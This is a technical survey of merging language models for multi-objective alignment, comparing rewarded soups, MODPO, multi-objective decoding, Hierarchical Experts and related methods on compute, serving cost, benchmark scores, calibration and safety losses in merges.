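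Plain averaging of the same three models reached 0.037 with random search, a better result than the block-by-block merge. A more flexible merge can therefore do worse than a simple one if the developer searches poorly for its mixing weights. Agarwal and colleagues also acknowledge that evaluation remains a bottleneck with their method.

Chen and colleagues gave every layer of Qwen3-4B its own mixing weight when merging a version that reasons at length with one that answers directly. They looked for the best trade-offs between accuracy and answer length. To reduce the number of evaluations, their search first compares the two source models, then concentrates on the layers where they differ most. It tested 40 merges, including eight to get started, and found a better set of trade-offs than three other layer-by-layer searches with the same budget, although the researchers ran each method only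 once.

The last 32 evaluations took 9.84 hours on four consumer GPUs, or 39 GPU-hours. A standard Bayesian search took 15.73 hours, partly because it tested merges in batches and had to wait for the slowest one in each batch. Chen and colleagues attribute the whole difference to this scheduling, but raising the share of time the GPUs were busy from 73% to 93% would only cut the time to about 12.4 hours. The rest of the saving probably came from testing merges that wrote shorter answers.

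### The search for a corporate model

To build the self-hosted model described in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, T-Tech had to choose mixing weights for three source models with 32 billion parameters each. Training these models with reinforcement learning for instruction following, function calling and general chat took 28, 62 and 40 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or 4,160 GPU-hours in total. The merged model now handles 116 million internal requests a month.

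The developers merged the source models by spherical interpolation (SLERP), which moves along an arc between two models instead of a straight line:

$$\theta(t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_0 + \frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_1,$$

where $\Omega$ is the angle between the two lists of weights. SLERP takes two models at a time, so the developers first merged the instruction and function-calling models, then merged the result with the chat model. In the first stage, they tried five values for the attention weights in each block of layers, with complementary values for the other large matrices. The second stage used a single coefficient of 0.8. A grid search on validation data set all of these values.

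They also searched for the best settings of two methods that merge all three models at once.

| | Company chat test | Instruction following | Function calling, English | Function calling, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLERP in two stages | 69.6 | 79.9 | 72.3 | 66.0 |
| SLERP in one stage | 64.4 | 78.1 | 70.8 | 64.4 |
| TIES in one stage | 63.8 | 76.5 | 69.2 | 63.1 |
| Two stages, then polishing | 68.1 | 79.5 | 71.8 | 65.4 |

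The order of merging seemed to matter too. Adding the chat model last gave an average of 69.0 on the company chat test, compared with 65.1 and 66.0 for the other two orders.

The arc probably has little to do with these differences. Source models from one checkpoint usually differ by about 1% of the size of their weights, which makes the midpoint of the arc only about 0.001% longer than the ordinary average. When a merge is this close to a straight line, any order can produce any mix. The comparison of orders apparently used the same coefficients for every order, so each source model's share would have depended on when it was added. Likewise, the two-stage merge may have beaten the one-stage merge because the developers could tune it block by block.

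The polishing run was a short round of supervised fine-tuning on the merged model, meant to fix small formatting errors from the merge. The developers tried several data mixtures. The best one raised a public chat benchmark from 93.9 to 94.1 but lowered all four scores in the table, so they dropped it.

By the estimate above, generating 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens with each of 100 candidates of this size would take about 18 GPU-hours, less than 0.5% of the GPU-hours used for training. Scoring would add to that, since the chat test uses a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, as a judge.

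### Tuning a joint run

To tune joint training, T-Tech's developers had to train eight configurations of an 8-billion-parameter model. In one, training on instructions and function calling together raised instruction following from 73.1 to 80.1 but lowered English function calling from 61.2 to 54.5. Adding the chat reward raised function calling to 62.3 but lowered instruction following to 68.7, below its starting score.

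The developers then trained two joint models at full size. The better one scored close to the merged model on every test and beat it on chat, but only after starting from a model already trained for general chat and using 1.7 times the budget of the other runs. They argue that joint training would need a new search like this for every capability they add.

Testing a merge takes far less compute than a joint training run. Wu and colleagues' joint run at 8B took 3,138 GPU-hours, enough to test about 4,000 merges with the long answers assumed above. Even a joint run one tenth as long would take as much compute as testing about 400 merges.

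Training the source models separately still requires trial runs. For the function-calling model alone, T-Tech's developers compared twelve data settings on the 8-billion-parameter model, varying the share of plain-text answers, the share of requests that no available tool could handle, and the split between English and Russian. They then checked two of those choices with further runs at 32 billion parameters. Merging let them set the balance between objectives by evaluation, but they still needed training trials to find the right data and rewards for each source model.

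## Serving many preferences from one system

The break-even points for training are based on the assumption that joint training needs a new run for every trade-off. The preference-conditioned model in *UC-MOA* was an exception because it covers a range of trade-offs after one round of training. Other methods do too, and some of them are easier to serve than merged models.

### Training one model for every preference

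*Rewards-in-Context* puts the preference in the prompt:

1. Reward models score every answer in a dataset on each objective.
2. The developer writes these scores into the prompt and uses supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to produce the answer that earned them.
3. The model writes new answers to prompts that ask for high scores, and the developer trains it further on the best ones.
4. At serving time, a formula turns the user's preferences into target scores, which go into the prompt.

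*Rewards-in-Context* uses no reinforcement learning and serves all users with one set of weights, but the model has to respond to small differences between numbers in its prompt. *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing pairs of preference settings and counting how often every objective's score moved in the same direction as its weight. For helpfulness and harmlessness, this held for 69% of pairs with *Rewards-in-Context* and for all pairs with a rewarded soup.

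In *Conditional Language Policy* (2024), Wang, Kidambi and colleagues trained on many trade-offs in one run. Each training step draws a random set of reward weights, blends several sets of parameters in those proportions, and updates them to raise the weighted reward. Training therefore optimises the blends themselves, whereas a rewarded soup blends parameters only after training. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, object that a model trained on all weightings can't match the performance of a model trained for a single weighting at that weighting.

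Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, apply the preference in the last layer. A language model ends in an output head, a matrix $W$ that turns the internal state $h$ into a score for every possible next token. Their system, MAHALO, has one head per objective on top of a shared network. The heads start as slightly altered copies of the original, and a single DPO run trains them and the shared network together, sending each comparison through the head for its objective. To serve a user with preferences $\mu_i$, the system adds up the heads' scores:

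$$\sum_i \mu_i\,(W_i^\top h) = \Big(\sum_i \mu_i W_i\Big)^{\!\top} h.$$

The right-hand side merges the weights of the heads. Because each head is linear, merging them gives exactly the same scores as running them separately.

On Llama-3.1-8B, an even mix of three heads scored 0.639 for helpfulness, 0.369 for honesty and 0.248 for truthfulness, compared with 0.613, 0.322 and 0.215 for a soup of separately trained DPO models. The gap was much smaller on data where the helpfulness and honesty preferences disagreed. There, the mix scored 0.612 for helpfulness and 0.353 for honesty, and the soup scored 0.607 and 0.350.

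Switching between heads also changes the scores very little. Using only the honesty head instead of only the helpfulness head raised honesty from 0.347 to 0.352 and lowered helpfulness from 0.631 to 0.626. The heads seem to offer one good compromise rather than a wide choice of trade-offs, probably because the objectives share every layer except the last.

Serving a model with MAHALO takes little extra memory or time. With two heads on a 7-billion-parameter model, memory rose by 7% and the time per answer by 13%. Generation speed fell only from 67.0 to 66.7 tokens per second, so most of the extra time must have come from longer answers.

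### How many runs MODPO needs

Multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO) makes joint training cheaper but still needs one run per trade-off. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, start from the identity behind DPO and replace the single reward with a weighted sum, $\mu_1 r_1 + \mu_2 r_2$. Solving for $r_2$ and substituting it into the model of human preferences gives the loss

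$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\mu_2}\,\Delta - \frac{\mu_1}{\mu_2}\big[r_1(x,y_w) - r_1(x,y_l)\big]\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference of log-ratios in the ordinary DPO loss. The comparisons concern objective 2, and a reward model supplies $r_1$.

Suppose the comparisons are about helpfulness, $r_1$ measures harmlessness, and the two have equal weights. If the more helpful answer scores 3 points lower on harmlessness, the second term adds 3 inside the brackets. At the start of training, when $\Delta = 0$, the push towards the more helpful answer is proportional to $1 - \sigma(3) \approx 0.05$. Without the second term, it would be about ten times as strong, since $1 - \sigma(0) = 0.5$.

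MODPO's reward weights are part of its loss, so changing them means training the language model again. For $N$ objectives and $M$ trade-offs, it needs $N-1$ reward models, which the developer can train once or download, and $M$ language-model runs. Zhou and colleagues say each run takes about as much compute as ordinary DPO, and report using a third of the compute of joint reinforcement learning. The baseline that *MetaAligner* (2024) calls MODPO serves all objectives with one model, but it is a different method, controllable DPO, which takes target scores as an input.

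### Mixing predictions during generation

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the same source models as a rewarded soup but combines their predictions instead of their weights. By the identity behind DPO, the best policy for reward $r_i$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r_i/\beta)$. If the preferences $\mu_i$ add up to one, the best policy for the weighted sum is therefore

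$$\pi(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\textstyle\sum_i \mu_i r_i(x,y)\Big) \;\propto\; \prod_i \pi_i(y|x)^{\mu_i}.$$

At each step, all the source models predict the next token. The system raises each model's probabilities to the power of that model's weight, $\mu_i$, multiplies them together, rescales the results to add up to one, and chooses a token. Suppose the helpful model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and "Sorry" 0.2, while the harmless model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With equal weights, "Sure" has a probability of 0.40. With three quarters of the weight on the helpful model, it has a probability of 0.62.

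MOD doesn't depend on linear mode connectivity, and the source models can have different architectures if they share a vocabulary. However, its formula is exact only for whole answers from ideally trained source models, and rescaling after every token makes it an approximation. Every source model must also process every token, so generation takes more compute as the number of objectives grows.

### Hierarchical Experts and what its cost table counts

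Li and colleagues try to keep the range of MOD at close to the serving cost of one model. Their method, Hierarchical Experts (HoE), has four steps:

1. Subtract the base from each source model and compress the difference into a LoRA adapter by singular value decomposition.
2. Merge the source models for a few chosen trade-offs, such as equal thirds, and compress those merges into adapters too.
3. Train small routers inside the network with PPO while the adapters stay frozen. Each router learns, for one trade-off, how much each adapter should contribute at each token.
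4. For a new user, mix the nearest settings. Preferences of (0.6, 0.4), for example, are halfway between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.3).

The table below compares the costs of aligning LLaMA2-7B with three objectives. It converts the reported hours on four A100 processors into GPU-hours. Inference cost is the time to generate an answer, relative to a single model. Args and PAD use additional models to steer each token, and MetaAligner uses a second model to rewrite finished answers.

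| Method | Stored parameters | Trained parameters | Training, GPU-hours | Source models, GPU-hours | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 7.48B | 0 | 0 | 504 | 1.0 |
| MOD | 7.48B | 0 | 0 | 504 | 3.10 |
| MODPO, 5 runs | 7.8B | 0.8B | 340 | – | 1.0 |
| Joint PPO, 5 runs | 7.8B | 0.8B | 840 | – | 1.0 |
| *Rewards-in-Context*, 7 runs | 7.64B | 0.64B | 364 | – | 1.0 |
| Args | 14B | 0.16B | not given | – | 2.02 |
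| MetaAligner | 14B | 0.16B | not given | – | 2.04 |
| PAD | 14B | 0.16B | not given | – | 2.98 |
| HoE | 7.64B | 8M | 26 | 504 | 1.23 |

The zeros for rewarded soups and MOD exclude the compute used to train the source models. This is fair for a developer who can download them, and Li and colleagues list that compute in a separate column. With it included, HoE takes 530 GPU-hours, more than the five MODPO runs or the seven *Rewards-in-Context* runs. Their claim that HoE takes much less training than MODPO therefore holds only if someone else has already trained the source models.

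The five MODPO runs cover only five trade-offs, at 68 GPU-hours each. At that rate, merging PPO source models takes less compute than MODPO for eight or more trade-offs. Part of the difference in compute comes from comparing PPO with DPO. Three DPO source models at about 68 GPU-hours each would take 204 GPU-hours, so merging them would take less compute than MODPO for four or more trade-offs.

The figure for *Rewards-in-Context* is also hard to interpret. One model trained with this method accepts any preference, so it's unclear why three objectives need seven runs. The appendix mentions nine models, apparently for different pairs and triples of objectives. If one run is enough, the total falls to 52 GPU-hours, about a tenth of the compute for three source models.

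The storage column assumes adapters of 0.16 billion parameters each on a shared base, with three for the soup and five for MODPO. According to the paper's text, soups and MOD need three separate 7B models, which would take up about 21 billion parameters if fully fine-tuned.

On a test with five equally weighted objectives, HoE averaged 62.1, compared with 61.1 for *Rewards-in-Context*, 60.0 for MOD and 58.2 for the soup. Li and colleagues found that HoE also beat soups and MOD throughout the two-objective comparisons, although *Rewards-in-Context* did slightly better at some balances of helpfulness and harmlessness. In another test, on a dataset none of the models had trained on, HoE scored 0.66 with helpfulness and harmlessness weighted equally, below the soup (0.74) and MOD (0.77). Its large leads over both methods came from settings that included humour.

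### Guiding a merged model

*Merge and Guide* combines merging with control during generation. The system first merges models trained on mixed rewards, the approach that Xie and colleagues introduced in *Bone Soups*, to suit the user's preferences. A guide then adjusts each prediction. The guide is a value model $V$, which estimates for every possible next token the reward that the finished answer will earn. The system picks the token with the highest value of

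$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\exp\big(\gamma\,V(x, y_{<t})[y_t]\big),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the guidance. Each objective has its own value model, which took an average of 22 GPU-hours to train. Running $N$ of them alongside the language model takes $N+1$ passes per token, but merging their weights reduces this to two. A developer can avoid training value models by using the log-ratio between a tuned model and its starting point as the guide, which takes three passes after merging.

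Xie and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-2 7B. The scores for each pair of objectives are hypervolumes, so higher is better.

| Method | Passes per token | Helpful and harmless | Helpful and humorous | Faithful and preferred summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rewards-in-Context* | 1 | 1.99 | 3.52 | 2.65 |
| MODPO | 1 | 4.74 | 6.79 | 1.98 |
| Joint PPO | 1 | 5.84 | 8.39 | 2.03 |
| Rewarded soup | 1 | 6.05 | 8.54 | 2.05 |
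| MOD | 2 | 6.22 | 8.22 | 2.02 |
| Merged mixed-reward models | 1 | 6.87 | 9.46 | 2.56 |
| The same, with a merged value model | 2 | 7.04 | 10.09 | 2.50 |
| The same, with separate value models | 3 | 7.18 | 10.95 | 2.58 |
| The same, with a merged log-ratio guide | 3 | 7.17 | 9.65 | 2.72 |

MOD and the rewarded soup are within 4% of each other on every pair, so MOD's second pass gave almost no benefit. Changing how the source models were trained helped much more and didn't increase the compute or memory needed for serving.

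Adding a merged value model doubles the number of passes. The value model raised hypervolume by 2% and 7% on the first two pairs but lowered it by 2% on the third. The paper's headline gain of 8.13% appears to be the average gain of the best variant for each pair.

These results are weaker evidence of how close each method comes to the true front. Hypervolume tends to rise with the number of useful models on a front, and the soup's small lead over joint PPO on helpfulness and harmlessness may reflect its eleven points to joint PPO's six. MODPO's low scores here also contrast with tests by Zhou and colleagues, who found it at least as good as joint reinforcement learning. The result for *Rewards-in-Context* on helpfulness and harmlessness is hard to reconcile with its strong results against HoE. Both papers ran it as a baseline for their own method, and the implementation may affect its scores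 as much as the method does.

### Why merged weights are hard to serve

A GPU has to read all of a model's weights to generate each token. Servers batch requests, generating the next token for many users in one pass, so that a single read serves all of them. This works only if the users are on the same weights. A rewarded soup has a different full set of weights for each preference, so two users with different preferences can't share a pass.

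Suppose 100 users each want a 500-token answer from an 8-billion-parameter model, and each sets three preferences differently. The model's weights take up 16 GB. An A100 GPU reads about 2 terabytes per second, so it takes about 8 milliseconds to read them.

| System | Weights in GPU memory | GPU time spent reading weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 full models, merged or jointly trained | 1,600 GB | 400 seconds |
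| Three full source models, merged on demand | 64 GB | 403 seconds |
| MOD with three full source models | 48 GB | 12 seconds |
| One model with three output heads | 18.1 GB | 4.5 seconds |
| Three adapters on a shared base, mixed for each user | 16.2 GB | 4 seconds |
| One model with preferences in the prompt | 16 GB | 4 seconds |

Merging on demand solves the memory problem, since a GPU that holds the source models can build a new merge in about 32 milliseconds, but users still have to take turns. MOD runs three models per token yet takes far less GPU time, because the same three models serve everyone. Arithmetic and the stored conversations would add at least several seconds to the shorter times, so the real gap is large but less than a hundredfold.

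The gap almost disappears if the source models are adapters. For a user with mixing weights $\lambda_i$, each adapted layer computes

$$W_0x + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(A_i x).$$

The first term uses the shared base, so one pass can cover all 100 users, and the second needs only three small adapters and each user's $\lambda_i$. The result is the same as merging the adapters into the full weights. The formula therefore shows that a rewarded soup doesn't have to expand its adapters into full weights before serving, contrary to what Li and colleagues say. HoE combines its adapters in almost the same way. Its inference cost of 1.23 suggests that the small matrices take longer in practice than their size implies.

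Rules such as TIES are harder to serve this way because the merged change isn't a weighted sum of the source models' changes, so each setting needs its own compressed adapter. At 0.08 GB each, 100 adapters would take 8 GB, and Li and colleagues note that the S-LoRA serving system can run more than a hundred on one GPU. Compression can reduce quality, though. When they turned a fully fine-tuned mathematics model into a rank-128 adapter, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 70.6 to 66.3.

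Heavy traffic also reduces the batching problem. If 10,000 people use the 100 settings at once, each full model has about 100 users and can fill its own batch. The developer still needs at least twenty 80 GB GPUs to hold the weights. Rounding preferences to five settings would cut the weights to 80 GB in total and let more users share each model.

At the rates in the cost table, training for all 100 settings would take 16,800 GPU-hours with joint PPO and 6,800 with MODPO, compared with 504 for training three source models. Serving preserves that saving if the source models are adapters. If they are fully fine-tuned and traffic is light, each answer would use up some of the GPU time saved in training.

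## Whether a merged model matches joint preference training

Comparisons based on reinforcement learning give conflicting results on whether a merged model matches a jointly trained one. Joint training beat rewarded soups in *Rewards-in-Context*, while Xie and colleagues found that rewarded soups did slightly better. According to *MAVIS* (2025), a 2024 method, probably *Conditional Language Policy*, beat rewarded soups across the Pareto front.

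### A benchmark with three objectives

Yang and colleagues compared merging with joint DPO training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and sorted ten preference datasets into five groups by what the annotators had judged: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness with honesty, and helpfulness with harmlessness. One DPO run per group produced five source models. They merged these models using 12 published rules and their own, RESM, a modified version of TSVM.

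Joint training used the pooled datasets, with the mixture prepared in three ways. The first is a heuristic that fixes the ratio of honesty and harmlessness data to helpfulness data. The second selects data with ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers on several dimensions. The third filters out conflicting examples using Hummer, a measure of conflict between preference datasets.

Eight tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and conversation measured helpfulness. HaluEval-Wild measured honesty as the share of answers without made-up content. The harmlessness score averaged two tests: Salad-Bench, which counts safe answers, and OR-Bench, which checks whether a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous. If $s_d$ is the score on objective $d$ and $s_d^0$ is the score before DPO, the normalised gain is

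$$G = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{d} \frac{s_d - s_d^0}{s_d^0}.$$

On Llama-3, RESM raised helpfulness by 1.4%, honesty by 8.8% and harmlessness by 34.7%, an average gain of 14.97%. The last column of the table below shows the Llama-3 gain recalculated from the individual test scores, using only Salad-Bench to measure harmlessness.

| | Llama-3 | Mistral | Llama-3 without OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic mixture | 3.85% | 0.18% | 1.6% |
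| ArmoRM mixture | 7.68% | 1.21% | 2.2% |
| Hummer mixture | 10.16% | 1.53% | 2.4% |
| Plain averaging | 7.39% | 0.04% | 3.3% |
| Rewarded soup | 9.60% | −0.16% | 3.1% |
| Task arithmetic | 2.83% | 0.60% | 2.5% |
| TIES | 0.49% | 0.99% | −0.2% |
| DARE | 6.16% | 0.56% | 2.9% |
| Breadcrumbs | 9.24% | −0.26% | 4.2% |
| DELLA with TIES | 11.10% | 0.69% | −1.3% |
| TSVM | 13.00% | 2.45% | 1.3% |
| RESM | 14.97% | 3.36% | 3.0% |
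| Source model for helpfulness with harmlessness, unmerged | 9.68% | −2.35% | 0.6% |

(Breadcrumbs drops the largest and smallest changes from each task vector. DELLA drops changes at random, like DARE, but with odds that depend on their size.)

In the paper's published results, only two of the 13 merging rules, TSVM and RESM, beat the Hummer mixture on both models. Plain averaging, rewarded soups, task arithmetic and TIES all scored lower than Hummer on both. An early version of the paper claimed "the consistent superiority of model merging over data mixture approaches", but these results don't support that for merging in general.

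The rewarded soup may have a larger gain than Hummer on Llama-3, because the paper's Hummer row seems to contain arithmetic errors. The paper reports a harmlessness average of 73.21 for Hummer, but its scores on the two tests, 92.10 and 50.11, average 71.1. Its helpfulness average is also 0.3 points too high. With both averages corrected, Hummer's gain is about 8.8%, slightly below the soup's 9.60%.

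### Where the gain on Llama-3 comes from

About 12 of the 15 percentage points of RESM's normalised gain on Llama-3 come from OR-Bench. The original model answered 26.97% of the harmless requests in this test, and the RESM merge answered 69.27%. Refusing fewer harmless requests is an improvement, but it makes a model more useful rather than safer, and it is weak evidence on whether merging reconciles helpfulness with harmlessness.

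On Salad-Bench, the share of unsafe answers rose from 8.8% before DPO to 10.1% after the RESM merge. With the Hummer mixture it fell to 7.9%. The test has 1,817 prompts, so the standard error of each score is about 0.7 points. The gap between RESM and Hummer is probably real, but RESM's increase over the original model could be chance. The normalised gain hides this loss because a large improvement on one test can outweigh a decline on another. A developer who cares most about safety might prefer to set a minimum for it. *MAVIS* describes MOPO, a method that does this during training by improving one objective without letting the others fall below a threshold.

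Without OR-Bench, plain averaging and the rewarded soup do as well as RESM, and TSVM scores below the Hummer mixture. The remaining differences depend heavily on honesty, which HaluEval-Wild measures with only 500 prompts. RESM leads Hummer there by 2.6 points (58.2 against 55.6), and each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

One of the unmerged source models also did nearly as well as the best mixture. Training only on the data that covers both helpfulness and harmlessness produced a gain of 9.68%, more than either plain averaging or the rewarded soup. A developer who tried this data first would have needed one run instead of five. However, the same training lowered Mistral's honesty score from 62.17 to 50.60, so a developer couldn't have relied on it in advance.

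The Mistral results are better evidence for merging, because Mistral already answered 74.68% of the OR-Bench requests, which left less room for one test to dominate. On Mistral, RESM beat the Hummer mixture on helpfulness and both harmlessness tests, and was slightly behind on honesty (61.50 against 62.05). Without OR-Bench, RESM is still ahead, with a gain of 3.4% against 2.2%. These gains are small, though, and Yang and colleagues tested 13 merging rules but only three mixtures, which gave merging more chances of a lucky score. Some rules also gave inconsistent results across models. DELLA with TIES came third on Llama-3 with a gain of 11.10%, but gained only 0.69% on Mistral.

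Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RESM is worse than the data mixtures at helpfulness on Llama-3. They suggest that almost every preference dataset rewards helpfulness to some extent, whatever its stated purpose. All five task vectors would then contain changes meant to improve helpfulness, and those changes can conflict even when the data is separated by objective, for instance between coding and common-sense questions.

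### Training in sequence

A developer can also train on the dataset groups one after another. Yang and colleagues tried this with DPO, first on helpfulness with honesty, then helpfulness with harmlessness, and finally helpfulness alone. They compared the resulting model with merges of three models trained separately from the same starting point.

On Llama-3, the sequential model gained 13.00% after two stages and 12.21% after three, while merging gained 13.47% with TSVM and 14.56% with RESM. Two DPO runs in sequence thus matched the gain of the TSVM merge of five source models in the main experiment. The sequential model's high OR-Bench score came with a fall in honesty, from 53.5 before DPO to 52.2 after the second stage.

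On Mistral, sequential training gained only 0.35%. Merging with RESM gained 2.83%, but no other merging rule gained more than 0.52%. If RESM's advantage holds in other settings, a good merging rule can outperform sequential training, but results from the common rules give little reason to expect this.

### What the comparison cost to run

Yang and colleagues used 16 A100 GPUs but don't report GPU-hours. Splitting the data among five DPO runs takes the same compute as one joint run on all of it, according to the $6PD$ rule. The two mixtures that filter their data complicate the comparison.

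ArmoRM has 8 billion weights, about as many as the model in training, so scoring the data takes about $2PD$ operations. DPO takes about $8PD$ with its reference model. If the filter keeps a share $k$ of the data, the joint run needs less compute than the source runs when

$$2PD + 8kPD < 8PD,$$

which means $k < 0.75$. Hummer needs feedback from GPT-4 instead, so its cost depends mainly on the price of that service.

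The search for training settings used far more compute than any of the merges. For each source model, the researchers tried four strengths of the DPO penalty and two learning rates, then kept the best result. A full search takes eight runs per source model, or 40 in total, and uses as much compute as eight joint runs on the unfiltered data. For the heuristic mixture, they describe a choice between three data ratios. If the joint runs didn't get an equally thorough search, the comparison is biased towards merging.

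Overall, the benchmark suggests that a merge can match joint DPO training at about this size. It doesn't show a clear advantage.

### Restoring abilities lost during alignment

Alignment training can damage abilities a model already had, which researchers call the alignment tax. A developer can try to undo this damage by averaging the aligned model with an earlier version of itself. Of all the uses of merging, this probably takes the least compute, because both models already exist and need no further training.

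*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on models with 1.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each model was trained with DPO on about 61,000 comparisons, then merged with its pre-DPO version. The table shows the average score on 12 ability tests and the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges answer quality.

| | Qwen1.5-7B: abilities | Qwen1.5-7B: AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B: abilities | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval |
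|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 57.3 | 10.7 | 57.7 | 22.9 |
| After DPO | 58.4 | 11.7 | 58.0 | 24.1 |
| Averaged once, after DPO | 58.2 | 10.0 | 56.8 | 24.1 |
| Merged once with TIES | 59.0 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 24.3 |
| Merged at every step with DARE | 59.5 | 11.9 | 59.3 | 25.7 |

DPO slightly raised the average ability score of both models, so there was little lost ability for merging to recover, though Qwen's coding score did fall from 23.0 to 22.1. A single merge after training removed Qwen's entire AlpacaEval gain. On Llama-3, averaging kept the gain but lowered abilities below their level before DPO.

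Lu and colleagues did better by merging during training. At each step $t$, their optimiser combines the usual update $\Delta\theta^{(t)}$ with the change $\tau$ that supervised fine-tuning had made to the original pretrained model:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} + (1-\alpha)\,F(\Delta\theta^{(t)}) + \alpha\,F(\tau).$$

Here $F$ randomly drops part of each change, as in DARE. The best $\alpha$ tested was $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and large values made training unstable. Merging less often, every 5 to 200 steps, moved the answer-quality scores back towards those of ordinary training.

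As with the iterative method of Ghari and colleagues, the developer must set the balance between objectives before training, here by choosing $\alpha$. The optimiser must also keep $\tau$ in memory. In 16-bit format, this adds 2 bytes per weight (16 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model) to the 18 that DPO already needs. The method doesn't work with LoRA unless the earlier fine-tuning also used LoRA.

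### Restoring calibration

A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 80%. Researchers measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found that alignment training raised this error sharply in every model they tested. On difficult science questions, average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90%, with no matching improvement in accuracy.

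They merged instruction-tuned models with their pretrained versions. The table shows their results for Gemma-3-12B. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and ToxiGen tests for toxicity (higher scores are safer).

| Share of the aligned model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro calibration error | IFEval | Hard mathematics | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
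| 0% | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
| 50% | 44.1 | 0.265 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| 80% | 42.1 | 0.395 | 67.1 | 52.9 | 58.1 |
| 90% | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 100% | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

A merge that weighted its two parent models equally was more accurate than either on MMLU-Pro and halved the aligned model's calibration error. Hu and colleagues recommend this 50% share as a simple default that works well across benchmarks. It would be a poor choice for an assistant, because the score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 77.1 to 47.5.

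A 90% share raised MMLU-Pro accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered the calibration error by about a fifth, while IFEval fell by less than a point. But the ToxiGen score dropped from 86.4 to 58.2. A developer who tuned the merge for accuracy, calibration and instruction following would have picked a model that had lost most of its measured protection against toxicity.

The 90% merge did not preserve instruction following on every model either. On Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval fell from 73.0 to 39.2, while linear interpolation between the two parents' scores gives 66.5. This clearly violates the connectivity hypothesis behind rewarded soups, as does the ToxiGen result for Gemma, where interpolation gives 82.1. The hypothesis may hold better between models with different alignment training than between an aligned model and its pretrained base.

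A developer who only wants better calibration can use the simpler method of temperature scaling, which divides all the model's scores by one number before converting them into probabilities. Hu and colleagues object that it needs labelled examples for each task and can't improve accuracy. But it leaves the model's ranking of possible answers unchanged, so it avoids the risk of merging unsafe weights back in.

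### How a merge can lose safety

An unsafe source model can make the merged model unsafe. *AlignMerge* (2025) summarises experiments by Hammoud and colleagues in which one misaligned model could dominate the merged model's behaviour on safety tests. The merged model's scores for language modelling and ordinary tasks hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

The Gemma results are consistent with this. Mixing in only 10% of the pretrained model erased about two thirds of the aligned model's advantage on ToxiGen, so giving an unsafe model a small mixing weight may provide little protection. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because every mix containing at most 50% of the aligned model scored between 43.2 and 43.3. The benchmark seems to detect abrupt changes better than gradual ones.

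Hu and colleagues argue that a merge can't add risk beyond that of the pretrained model, which anyone can download. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B contradict the claim that merges are always at least as safe as the base. The base scored 60.3 on ToxiGen, and the nine merges scored slightly lower, between 57.8 and 59.3. The argument also doesn't address the usual reason for testing safety, which is to protect a model's users. A company that replaces an aligned assistant with a merge exposes its users to more unsafe answers, even if a worse model is available elsewhere.

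Song and Zheng warn that a merged model can behave unsafely in ways that none of its constituents do, so checking every source model isn't enough. The benchmark by Yang and colleagues contains a likely example. Every Llama-3 model they trained, separately or in sequence, scored at least 89.8 on Salad-Bench, but the DARE merge in the comparison with sequential training scored 85.8, meaning that 14.2% of its answers were unsafe.

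The cause may be that the merge adds the task vectors together. If each source run makes the model slightly more likely to answer, their sum can make it too likely to answer. The same DARE merge answered 85.8% of the requests in OR-Bench, up from 27.0% for the original model. Averaging should limit this effect, and the plain average of the same models scored 89.6 on Salad-Bench.

Safety-aware merging rules are meant to prevent such losses. According to *AlignMerge*, SafeMERGE compares each layer of a fine-tuned model with a safety-aligned reference model and restores the layers whose changes point in a different direction. This made Llama-2 and Qwen models less harmful with almost no loss of usefulness. However, the developer needs a suitable reference model, and other merges are not guaranteed to be safe. Song and Zheng also mention methods that run the model on examples and study its internal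 activity to find the weights that matter for safety.

### The compute for safety tests

Yang and colleagues' two harmlessness tests have 3,136 prompts between them. The estimates below use the speeds assumed earlier for testing candidates, with 1,000 tokens for each prompt and answer and a judge with 8 billion weights. (In the original benchmark, a dedicated safety model judged one test and GPT-4o the other.)

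| | 8 billion weights | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests, one merge | 0.17 GPU-hours | 1.3 GPU-hours |
| Both tests, 66 candidate merges | 11.5 | 83 |
| 14,700 prompts, one merge | 0.8 | 6 |
| 300,000 prompts, one merge | 17 | 120 |

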